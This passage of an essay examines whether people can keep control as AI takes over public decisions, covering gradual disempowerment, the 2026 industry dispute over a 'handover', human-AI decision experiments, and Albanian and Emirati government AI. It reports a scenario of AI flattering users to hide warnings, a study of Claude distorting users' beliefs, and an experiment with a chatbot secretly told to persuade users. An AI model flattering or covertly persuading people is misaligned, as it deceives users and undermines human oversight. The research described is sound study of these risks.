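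The essay argues that political leaders and the heads of AI companies would be even harder to disempower. They could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, and they are few enough to agree on a response. The essay therefore concludes that a few people would probably end up with extreme power, which would be bad but would not disempower everyone. Its rough guess is that the disempowerment of all humans by well-aligned AI (AI that reliably acts as people intend) is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

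Kulveit replied in the comments that it matters whom the AI obeys. If a government's AI serves the institution, the officials who nominally direct it will end up merely approving its decisions. If it serves the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist. He also doubts that people with formal power will keep real power. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, though the king now has almost no say in what it collects or how the government spends the money.

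Kulveit thinks wealth gives little protection against cultural influence, because culture largely determines what customers want. He says anonymous social-media accounts influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people who run them. The essay's author answered that humans would own the AI systems that produced culture, which weakens the comparison.

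Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed after trying to overrule Parliament, and James II was deposed. This is a fair criticism of the tax example, because rebels with ambitions of their own took power from the crown, whereas gradual disempowerment doesn't require AI to have any. But Kulveit's question about obedience doesn't depend on the history. An energy ministry's planning system might follow the law, the supplier's settings, the civil service's rules and the last minister's targets all at once. A new minister could find that it partly obeyed everyone and that no single person could redirect it.

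Both sides accept that most people could lose their influence, and they disagree mainly about whether the last few dozen powerful people would lose control too. Most people losing their influence would be enough to end joint steering in any democratic sense. If twelve owners directed all the AI in a country, humans would still be in charge, but most citizens would have no more say than under an AI ruler.

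One of the essay's two further objections is that gradual problems leave time to respond. But the institutions that would have to respond are the same ones losing their reasons to listen to people. The essay itself describes a scenario in which companies sell AI that flatters its users because truthful AI sells badly, so warnings never reach anyone. Its author found this scenario more convincing than expected, though still not very likely.

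The other objection is that handing decisions to aligned AI might be good. People are often selfish and incompetent, and the essay suggests that refusing to hand control to something better could be a grave mistake. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people would lose influence, but that can't settle whether the handover would be good, which depends partly on whether human control matters for its own sake.

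### Vallor on "superhuman" AI

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024) that calling AI "superhuman" devalues human agency, whether the speaker is selling AI or warning against it. Calling a machine superhuman because it solves problems faster treats problem-solving as the main thing humans do. Vallor thinks this way of describing AI already makes people readier to give up control to it.

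At a conference in September 2023, Vallor challenged Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who warns that people may lose control of "superhuman" systems. She asked how a machine without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could be more than human just because it solved problems faster. She agreed with him that governments urgently need to regulate AI, but thought he could argue for that without calling the systems superhuman.

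Some of Vallor's essay is out of date. She wrote that the most ordinary human does vastly more than the most powerful AI system, which was easier to believe before AI agents could carry out long projects and solve problems that generations of mathematicians had failed to solve. But her main argument doesn't depend on AI being weak. AI may well be superhuman at finding the cheapest way to meet demand for electricity, and if that were all energy planning involved, the minister would only slow it down. But she also has to judge how much a rural blackout matters compared with higher bills and then face the people she decided against, and speed and accuracy don't measure how well she does that.

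Vallor gives a good reason not to conclude that AI should decide just because it calculates better, but her argument gives weaker support to the claim that people *must* decide. A system that felt nothing might still balance electricity bills against the risk of blackouts in a way that most citizens would endorse after careful thought. To establish that people must decide, Vallor would have to show that good judgement about other people's lives requires having experiences of one's own, or that citizens are entitled to a human decision even when it is worse.

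### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies began arguing publicly in November 2026 over whether people should ever step aside for AI. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity would safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems, and that in many cases it should. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, so her report is evidence that some staff hold this view but doesn't show how many.

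According to Mills, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and others argue that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational, and perhaps unethical, once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person. Proponents point to self-driving cars, which they say should replace most human driving once statistics show they are safer.

Driving is a convenient example because people mostly agree on what good driving is, so accident figures can show that a machine does it better. Much of the disagreement over energy is about what a plan should achieve, so no similar figure could show that AI had written a better one.

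Rival executives had already begun to speak out without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, told Mills that expecting a handover was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, though not everyone who expected one welcomed it.

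Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Amodei wants AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He compared the issue to old arguments about autocracy, saying that more efficient decisions wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. He also thought Axios had confused AI governing society, which he opposes, with AI completing a task from beginning to end, which he judges case by case. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) gives his examples of driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software, where he thinks more autonomy is often clearly desirable and could save many lives.

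Amodei's distinction works well for a cancer drug, since a company that lets AI design one hasn't let AI govern anybody. It works less well when the task is part of governing. AI could complete a task like "Connect wind farms to the grid in the most efficient order" from start to finish, but doing so would also make regional policy. In a 2024 essay that Mills cites, Amodei described a possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought "makes sense to reward in humans". Distributing resources this way would be both a task and a large part of government. The Straits Times noted that his November post did not address his earlier remarks.

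The distinction also does little to prevent gradual disempowerment, which could happen entirely by automating tasks. Firms and ministries could automate one job after another without anyone ever proposing that AI should rule. Amodei seems to recognise part of this danger. He said it may make sense to slow or stop the use of AI where it threatens severe job disruption, or where AI helps build more powerful AI without enough human supervision.

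He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, meaning that they praised human control without changing what they built. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with Amodei. The accusation has some merit. Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", which is close to Amodei's position, and both run companies that sell systems for automating increasingly long tasks. The executives all said they opposed a handover, but they disagreed about it in public and said much less about how many tasks AI could take over before that counted as a handover.

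### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft had committed to human control in writing two months earlier. On 14 September 2026 it published a 37-page draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which it intends to use in developing models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The code applies to Microsoft's own MAI models (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). In it, Microsoft predicts that AI will surpass people at most tasks within a decade, and calls controlling such a force "one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced" (quoted in MediaPost, 2026, *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft*).

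The draft limits how these models may behave, and Revell reports that it is meant to keep people in meaningful control of the development of superintelligence. Outsiders can also test a model against a published code, which they could not do with the executives' statements in November.

However, the code covers only how the model behaves. It can't make an energy ministry keep enough skilled staff to manage without the model, or stop officials from approving everything the model produces. People can gradually stop giving orders to a model even if it is perfectly obedient.

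### The last word, understanding and taking power back

People who want humans to stay "in charge" may be making any of three claims:

- **The last word.** A person should be able to approve or reject a decision before it takes effect.
- **Understanding.** People should know why the decision came out as it did.
- **Taking power back.** People should be able to end AI's role in a kind of decision and manage without it.

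People often run these together, but an arrangement can satisfy some of them and not others.

| Arrangement | Last word | Understanding | Taking power back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minister signs plans she can't follow, but employs a team that could replace the AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI balances the grid every second by simple published rules, which parliament can repeal | No | Yes | Yes |
| Well-informed citizens vote to give AI permanent control | Yes, once | Yes | No |

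The final say is the easiest of the three to write into law and the easiest to reduce to a formality. The British monarch still has to approve every act of Parliament, but none has refused since 1708. A minister's right to reject an AI's plan could also fall out of use if refusing always caused her more trouble than signing. Experiments can measure how often people overrule AI advice, but not whether they would keep doing so over decades of pressure to work faster.

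People can keep all their formal powers and still lose their understanding of what is happening. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science. Ministers already rely on engineers whose work they can't follow, but other engineers can check that work and explain it to them. Harari's fear is more serious because the people who do the checking wouldn't understand the work either.

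The power to take back control is most relevant to gradual disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to restore it. By this definition, a society could delegate a great many decisions to AI and still be in charge, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

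Amodei's position fits this third claim best. A passenger can't approve each turn a self-driving car makes, so anyone who accepts such cars has given up final authority over individual decisions. Citizens could still withdraw permission for the cars through democratic processes.

Some people hope to build AI that helps humans keep this power. A commenter in *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, an online discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, favours corrigible AI, which accepts correction from its user. The commenter compares it to prosthetic legs, which go where their wearer wants, and contrasts it with being carried around in a sedan chair. The comparison is a good one, but a person with complete control of their prosthetic legs still can't walk if the legs break. Similarly, being able to switch off corrigible AI wouldn't ensure that people could cope without it.

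Coping afterwards requires spare capacity. An energy ministry would have to keep paying its sixty modellers, and perhaps have them run the planning process without AI for a month each year. That money would look wasted in every year when nothing went wrong, so the pressures that make a human veto hard to sustain would threaten this safeguard too. It would still be much less of a burden than having people approve every decision, because the modellers would need to be competent but not as fast as the AI.

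Under joint steering, humans can share decisions with AI and still keep the power to take control back, as long as they remain free to end the arrangement. They lose that power under practical inseparability, where parting from AI would do more harm than anyone would accept. Anyone who thinks humans must be able to take power back can therefore welcome AI into government, but has to oppose letting a ministry become so dependent on AI that it can't do without it.

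## Who decides when people and AI decide together

Whether people could take power back from AI depends partly on how much they still contribute to the decisions they share with it. For simple decisions, researchers can measure this by comparing what each side would have decided alone with what the two decide together. The method becomes unreliable once people use AI to form their opinions.

### A hundred decisions

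Suppose an official at the energy ministry and an AI system each judge whether 100 proposed wind farms would overload the local power lines. Every answer is yes or no, and engineers later find out which answers were right. The official writes down her answer before she sees the AI's, and she makes the final decision.

The official and the AI agree in 60 cases. In the other 40, only the AI is right 30 times and only the official is right 10 times. She switches to the AI's answer in 34 of these, rightly in 29 and wrongly in 5.

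| | She switches to the AI's answer | She keeps her own | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 29 | 1 | 30 |
| Official was right | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 34 | 6 | 40 |

The official adds four correct decisions to what the AI would have achieved alone, entirely by overruling it in six cases. In the 40 disagreements, the pair is right 34 times (29 + 5), while the AI alone would have been right 30 times and the official alone 10 times. The 60 agreements don't affect this comparison because the official, the AI and the pair all give the same answer. Still, the AI seems to make most of the decisions, since the final decision matches its answer in 94 cases (60 + 34) and the official's first answer in only 66 (60 + 6).

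The match with the AI would be 94 however well she chose those six cases. If she is right in *k* of them, the pair is right in

24 + 2*k*

of the disagreements. That ranges from 24, if she overrules the AI only when it is right, to 36, if she overrules it only when it is wrong. At *k* = 3 the pair does exactly as well as the AI alone, so she helps only if more than half of her overrulings are right. A high rate of agreement with AI therefore can't show that the human has become a formality, and a high rate of overruling can't show that she is useful.

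Measuring reliance separately for good and bad advice is more informative. When the official and the AI disagree, she follows it in 29 of the 30 cases where it is right (97%), but keeps to her own judgment in only 5 of the 10 where she is right. She therefore still relies on the AI too much, even though the two together do better than the AI alone.

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) uses "complementarity" to mean that a human and an AI make fewer errors together than either would alone. The official and the AI have complementarity, but anyone can still tell from the log whose answer prevailed each time they disagreed.

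Decisions with more than two options are harder to analyse because, as *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* points out, a pair may choose something that neither member first proposed. For example, the official might want a new power line, the AI might recommend a battery, and they might then agree to move the wind farm. Both first answers clearly influenced the result, but finding out who contributed what would require a record of their reasons as well as their answers.

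### When the official's first view comes from AI

Now suppose the AI summarises each file and the official reads the summary before she writes down her first answer. She might then agree with the AI in 90 of 100 cases. If she switches to the AI's answer in four of the remaining ten and keeps her own in six, the final decision matches the AI's answer in 94 cases and her first answer in 96. By the measure that earlier showed her with less influence than the AI, she now has slightly more, even though the AI may well have more influence than before.

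The ministry could correct for this by giving some officials, chosen at random, the files without the summaries. If these officials rejected 40% of the wind farms and those who read the summaries rejected 55%, the ministry would know that the summaries had changed at least 15 decisions in every 100, but not which ones. No official could say whether her own decision was among them.

Even this comparison needs officials who can judge the files without AI. After twenty years, everyone in the ministry may have learned the job from AI, so an official who works without the summary for a day will still apply what AI taught her. The experiment would then measure the effect of one summary but not of twenty years of learning from AI.

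### Do people and AI do better together?

Most experiments avoid this difficulty by testing people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compares 370 results on a common scale, Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores typically vary.

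In the average experiment, people working with AI did considerably better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone (*g* = −0.23).

The result depended heavily on who was stronger. When people outperformed the AI, the pair beat both of them (*g* = 0.46), and when the AI outperformed people, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks:

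| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI, while people who are bad at it don't. In over 95% of the human-AI systems they studied, a person made the final decision, so whether this helped or hurt the result depended on how well that person knew the subject.

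The kind of task also mattered. Pairs lost accuracy when they chose from a fixed list of options (*g* = −0.27), but may have gained when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19, not clearly different from zero). An energy plan involves both kinds of work. These results suggest that a minister might do better to draft the plan with AI than to pick one of three plans that AI has finished.

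*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that these experiments predate today's leading language models and mostly tested systems that sort things into categories. The same researchers therefore built a successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which AI agents update by searching for new studies and extracting the results. Its October 2026 release reports 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI.

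| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The pattern is much the same, although the two analyses share almost no studies. The loss is larger in 2026, but the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap, so this doesn't show that pairs have got worse. The 2026 estimate also comes from only 171 results, because most of the studies didn't test the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand, so some errors may remain.

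In research from 2026, pairs of people and AI did better when they divided the work. This was only a correlation, but it fits the hotel reviews, where people could have let the AI detect the fakes. It also suggests that the common arrangement, in which AI makes a complete decision and a person reviews it, may be one of the weaker ways to combine them.

Some recent pairs of people and AI did beat both partners. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order with the help of a standard planning algorithm. Some also saw the recommendation of a language model that had reviewed the algorithm's advice. These teams scored 0.534 on average, about 10% higher than the 0.484 scored by the better alternative (people without the language model or the language model without people).

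*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found something similar with question-answering. People alone got 55.5% right. Working with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, raised their performance by 24 percentage points, and the pairs beat GPT-4o alone. People improved even on questions the AI couldn't solve alone, so they were not just copying its answers. A much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, still raised performance by 16 points, so the gap between the two models was much smaller with a human partner than without one.

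The best models of late 2026 are far stronger than GPT-4o, but published experiments lag behind them, and *AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take longer to appear. If the 2024 pattern holds, giving humans the final say on tasks with checkable answers will hurt results more as AI gets stronger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* draws a similar conclusion and adds that careful design of the collaboration can prevent this.

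### What happened to chess teams

Chess players have tested joint decision-making by people and computers for longer than almost anyone. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov later wrote that the computer had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics.

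In 2005 an online chess tournament let people and computers enter in any combination. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with computers could matter more than either strong players or strong computers. People who expect humans and AI to remain partners have cited the story ever since.

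Chess programs then became far stronger than any human. A grandmaster who overrules one today usually makes the position worse. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs, nearly all top-level games now end in draws. Players still choose openings and decide which lines the program examines, but the results show very little benefit from this.

A human reviewer can go from useful to harmful as the AI becomes more accurate, even if her own performance stays the same. Suppose she catches 90% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrules 1% of its correct answers. If the AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 yes-or-no cases, she corrects 90 of them and spoils 9 correct answers, a net gain of 81. If the AI makes only one error in 1,000, she corrects 0.9 errors on average and spoils about 10 correct answers, a net loss of about 9. She does more harm than good once the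 AI's error rate falls below about 1.1%.

The same could happen to an official who double-checks an AI's nearly perfect predictions of whether a power line will overload. It need not happen when she weighs the risk of blackouts against higher electricity bills, because there is no agreed standard for the best choice, as there is for winning at chess.

### Losing skill and handing over decisions

The official in the example can overrule the AI only because she can still judge a wind farm herself. There is some evidence that people lose this kind of skill quickly. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who use colonoscopies to look for growths that could turn into cancer. The doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI in the three months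 after.

This is a worrying drop in a short time, and it happened to doctors who had mastered the skill long before. But the study compared two periods, so something else that changed, such as the doctors' workload, may explain part of the drop. The study also doesn't show whether the doctors would have recovered with practice.

Learners may never acquire the skill. In 2025, Bastani and colleagues published an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems, but then did 17% worse in an exam without it than students who had never used it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. How a ministry uses AI could therefore matter as much as whether it does, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their much larger collection of studies can't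 settle how AI affects lasting skills.

Other research concerns people who could judge for themselves but don't. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and an AI assistant whose accuracy the researchers secretly controlled. In the first experiment, people's accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong, compared with people who had no assistant. Many participants evidently adopted wrong answers they would have avoided on their own.

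In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) examined about 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. They found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, although these were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Users tended to rate the risky conversations higher than others, so training a chatbot to please users might make the problem worse.

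Neither study followed officials at work. A puzzle takes a minute and has no consequences, but an official may have to explain why she approved a bad wind farm. That gives her a reason to check, though having hundreds of files to get through discourages it.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

AI might also change what people want. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, with 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot the researchers had built. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly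 persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the policy had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have shifted about 21 voters in 100 and the covert campaign about one, though the second estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

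The covert campaign failed partly because basic income seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the subject, so Velez and colleagues added economic news and topic suggestions to everyone's chatbot. Even then, 40% of the group never encountered it.

The rarity of the covert arguments doesn't fully explain their limited effect, however. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing mention is much less persuasive than a sustained discussion. Users also seem to have noticed something, because they rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

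The experiment is good evidence that a company would struggle to change many voters' minds by secretly adjusting its chatbot's instructions. Basic income should have been an easy subject, since few Americans have firm views on it. But the instructions were deliberately restrained, and a company could also train a model to be more persuasive. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures suggesting that chatbots would have few chances to influence users on politics in general. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

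Unlike these voters, an official who prepares an energy plan with AI discusses the plan with it every day. The closest comparison is a smaller test that Velez and colleagues ran before the main experiment. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was told either to present it favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. This modest effect came from one assigned task. An official might do hundreds of such tasks in a year, but nobody has shown whether the effects would add up.

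### Albania's AI minister

Governments have begun to give AI formal roles, although a title can suggest more power than a system has. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister. He said it would oversee all public procurement and make tenders "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times, *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis*, 2025). Later that month its avatar told parliament in a speech that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*, 2025).

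Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot. By August 2026, Rama was still saying that it would eventually help monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, also described AI in procurement as a goal, which she hoped to reach by the autumn of the following year, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*.

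In November 2026 Diella presented a new centralised procurement system in a video message (*Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, from the Albanian news site 24 Orë). Rama also announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni (*Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, 24 Orë). Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told DW that there was no public evidence that Diella had begun making decisions on its own.

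Charter97 (2026) relays a more favourable assessment from December by experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations, who said that Diella had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. This is hard to reconcile with Rama's statements eight months later, unless the experts meant more limited help than evaluating tenders.

The presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, the virtual minister, and a state agency, AKSHI, oversees the system. No published account describes a tender that Diella decided, so there is no known decision for them to overrule.

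Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency, AKSHI, of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the investigation was still open on Diella's first anniversary. If the accusations are true, Rama's promise had a serious gap, because the people who choose an AI system's data and instructions can take bribes even though the system can't.

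### The cabinet adviser in the United Arab Emirates

AI has a more substantial role in the United Arab Emirates. In June 2025 the government announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet and of the boards of all federal bodies from January 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE Government*. An advisory member can make recommendations but cannot vote.

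Later in 2026 the cabinet launched the Cabinet AI Advisor. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* describes it as 32 specialised AI advisers. They analyse policies and laws before the cabinet, estimate their financial, economic, social and environmental effects, and make recommendations. The system also follows up on how ministries carry out decisions. It therefore takes part in choosing, carrying out and revising policies, although the ministers formally decide.

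The cabinet also approved an AI-supported system for *issuing* its decisions, meant to keep government work going and speed up decision-making. The announcement says the system will operate "within a governed framework" but doesn't explain how much of the process AI will handle. This part of the programme could most affect who decides, because the system might release decisions when certain conditions hold rather than only draft their text.

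Under a UAE decree-law reported in December 2026, federal bodies may use AI to make decisions, but not to exercise discretionary powers, which require an official to weigh considerations and choose (Al Amir, *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*). AI may still analyse such matters and recommend what to do. The law also requires human oversight in proportion to the risk, and officials must tell people when AI played a substantive part in preparing a decision that affects them legally.

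Ministers can overrule the AI, and the law requires them to make any choice that involves discretion. Nobody outside the government knows how often they disagree with it. The public has no record like the official's log of 100 cases, so it can't tell a cabinet that carefully considers each recommendation from one that approves them all. The AI also works from an "approved set of inputs and sources", so whoever approves that set has some influence before the ministers meet.

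Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, took a similar step in September 2026. Its Executive Council held its first meeting with an agentic AI platform, and AI tools shaped the discussion of major public programmes, according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026). The crown prince, who chairs the council, approved the expansion of a liveability strategy and a nurseries project. Nothing published shows whether he would have decided differently without the platform.

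### Dependence runs mostly one way

Of the three grades of inseparability, the evidence best supports the practical kind, and so far only outside government. A top correspondence player who gave up chess programs would lose, and a clinic whose doctors had lost some of their skill would miss more growths if it switched off its AI. But Albania could retire Diella without disrupting any publicly known tender, and the Emirati cabinet governed without an AI adviser until 2026. That may change quickly. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* describes a plan, announced in April 2026, to deploy AI agents across half of the Emirati government's sectors within two years. If ministries stop training people for the work these agents take over, going back will become difficult.

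There is much less evidence for functional inseparability, which requires each side to need the other. The inventory teams did about 10% better than the best alternative, but either people or AI could have ordered the stock alone. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues left out tasks that people and AI can do only together, so it can't show how common such tasks are. In chess, the human needs the program far more than the reverse. The Emirati AI needs ministers for discretionary decisions because a law requires it, and the government that wrote the law could change it.

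No experiment has found constitutive inseparability, and it is not clear how one could. When an official has formed her first view with AI, no one can use a log to separate her contribution from the AI's, but comparing officials who used AI with officials who didn't can show how much difference it made on average. A ministry that wanted to be able to measure this could ask officials to write down their own judgement before they consult AI, and have a few teams work without it. This would be easier to start while the ministry still employs people who learned the job without AI.

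## Legitimacy and responsibility for joint decisions

Even if the energy ministry knew exactly how much its AI had influenced the ten-year plan, people who lost out under the plan could still ask why they should obey it and whom to blame if it failed. The first question is about legitimacy, which gives a public decision rightful authority over the people it binds. The second is about responsibility, and either can exist without the other. A dictator may be fully responsible for an energy plan he had no right to impose, and a plan passed by a lawfully elected parliament may fail through nobody's fault.

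### Danaher's argument against algocracy

John Danaher, a philosopher of law, argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that governments can lose legitimacy by relying on algorithms. He uses "algocracy" to mean government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so structure and limit what people can contribute to them. A tax authority, for example, could be algocratic if its software chose whom to audit, even if inspectors could overrule every choice.

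Danaher sets aside the familiar complaint that such systems collect data in secret. His concern is opacity, which means that people can't understand how a system reaches its results. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and to understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits how far people can do either.
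3. Therefore, reliance on these systems threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

The first premise depends on what makes a procedure legitimate. Some philosophers consider only its results and others only how it treats people, but Danaher thinks both matter. If only results counted, a court could treat witnesses cruelly whenever this made its verdicts more accurate. But nobody could object to a respectful process that clearly led to bad decisions if treatment were all that mattered. Opacity therefore counts against a system's legitimacy, but good results could outweigh it.

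Danaher models his argument on the philosopher David Estlund's case against epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Estlund thinks that even if experts can tell which policies would work, they have no right to rule unless they can justify their decisions in terms everyone else can understand.

Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses. Human storekeepers put books with other books, but Amazon's "chaotic storage" algorithm puts each item wherever there is free shelf space. This wastes less, though workers can't find anything unless the algorithm plots their route. They know what the system is for but can't follow how it works. Danaher expects the same in government, because companies and officials keep their algorithms secret, machine-learning systems generate their own rules, and each new algorithm is built on top of many others. He thinks citizens must be able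 to examine and criticise the factors a system uses to look for likely tax evaders, not just know in general terms that it does so.

Danaher's standard is demanding. Few citizens could examine a central bank's models, yet most people don't conclude that its interest rates lack authority. Danaher accepts that deference to experts is already normal, but sees it as a compromise we should probably give up if we can. Under a weaker premise, parliament could delegate decisions that most people can't follow, as long as it understood what it was delegating and could take the power back. The energy ministry might meet this condition but not Danaher's.

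The first premise also doesn't specify *who* must take part. Joint steering always involves some person, but if that person is the minister, a farmer who loses a field to a new power line may have no more say than he would under a fully automatic system.

### Why no single remedy is enough

Danaher doesn't want governments to dismantle their algorithms, which help run electricity grids efficiently and catch tax evaders. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that algorithms could also treat minorities more fairly than officials with unconscious biases do. Danaher replies that programmers can build the same biases into software, but he agrees that the possible gain in fairness counts. He therefore considers four ways to keep the algorithms without shutting people out.

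The simplest safeguard is human review. A European Union directive of 1995 gave people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made solely by automated processing. The General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced it in 2018, contains a similar right. Danaher thinks some systems will be too complex for anyone to review. Where review is possible, ordinary citizens and courts would have to rely on experts to tell them what the system had done, so rule by experts (epistocracy) would replace rule by algorithms (algocracy). The experiments on reliance also show that people often follow AI advice when they shouldn't, even if they could reject it.

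Another remedy is to improve people's ability to reason, with drugs or implants. Danaher proposed in 2013 that enhancement available to everyone would stop an expert elite from taking over. By 2016 he thought this solved the wrong problem. Bringing every citizen up to the level of the best human minds would close the gap between citizens and experts, but none of them could understand a system that sorts billions of data points.

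Danaher says less about sousveillance, or "watching from below", in which citizens use cameras and other devices to record those in power. A recording could prove that an official lied to the farmer about the route of the power line, but it couldn't explain why an algorithm had preferred that route.

The fourth remedy is partnership with algorithms, using machines either outside the body or built into it. In the external version, everyone has a personal AI assistant to explain the systems that govern them. Danaher objects that governments and large companies control the best data, and that most people would depend on someone else to build their assistant. He adds that strong chess players did badly in teams with computers because they second-guessed the machine too often. Successful partnership seemed to require deferring to the machine, which would turn citizens into recipients of advice.

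The objection about data has weakened since 2016. The farmer can now give a published energy plan to a cheap AI assistant and have it find every page that affects his land. The objection about dependence is still good, especially if the same company supplies his assistant and the ministry's planning system.

A supporter of the extended mind thesis might say that the assistant is part of the farmer's mind, so the farmer already understands whatever it understands. Danaher thinks legitimate participation requires conscious understanding. He replies that a calculator doesn't provide this even if it is part of the user's mind, because people who use one don't consciously follow its operations.

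### Integrating people with machines

The posthuman answer to algocracy, or rule by algorithms, is a partnership in which the technology is built into people. If citizens could think the way the system does, it would no longer be opaque to them. Danaher's first objection is that this is highly speculative and perhaps incoherent.

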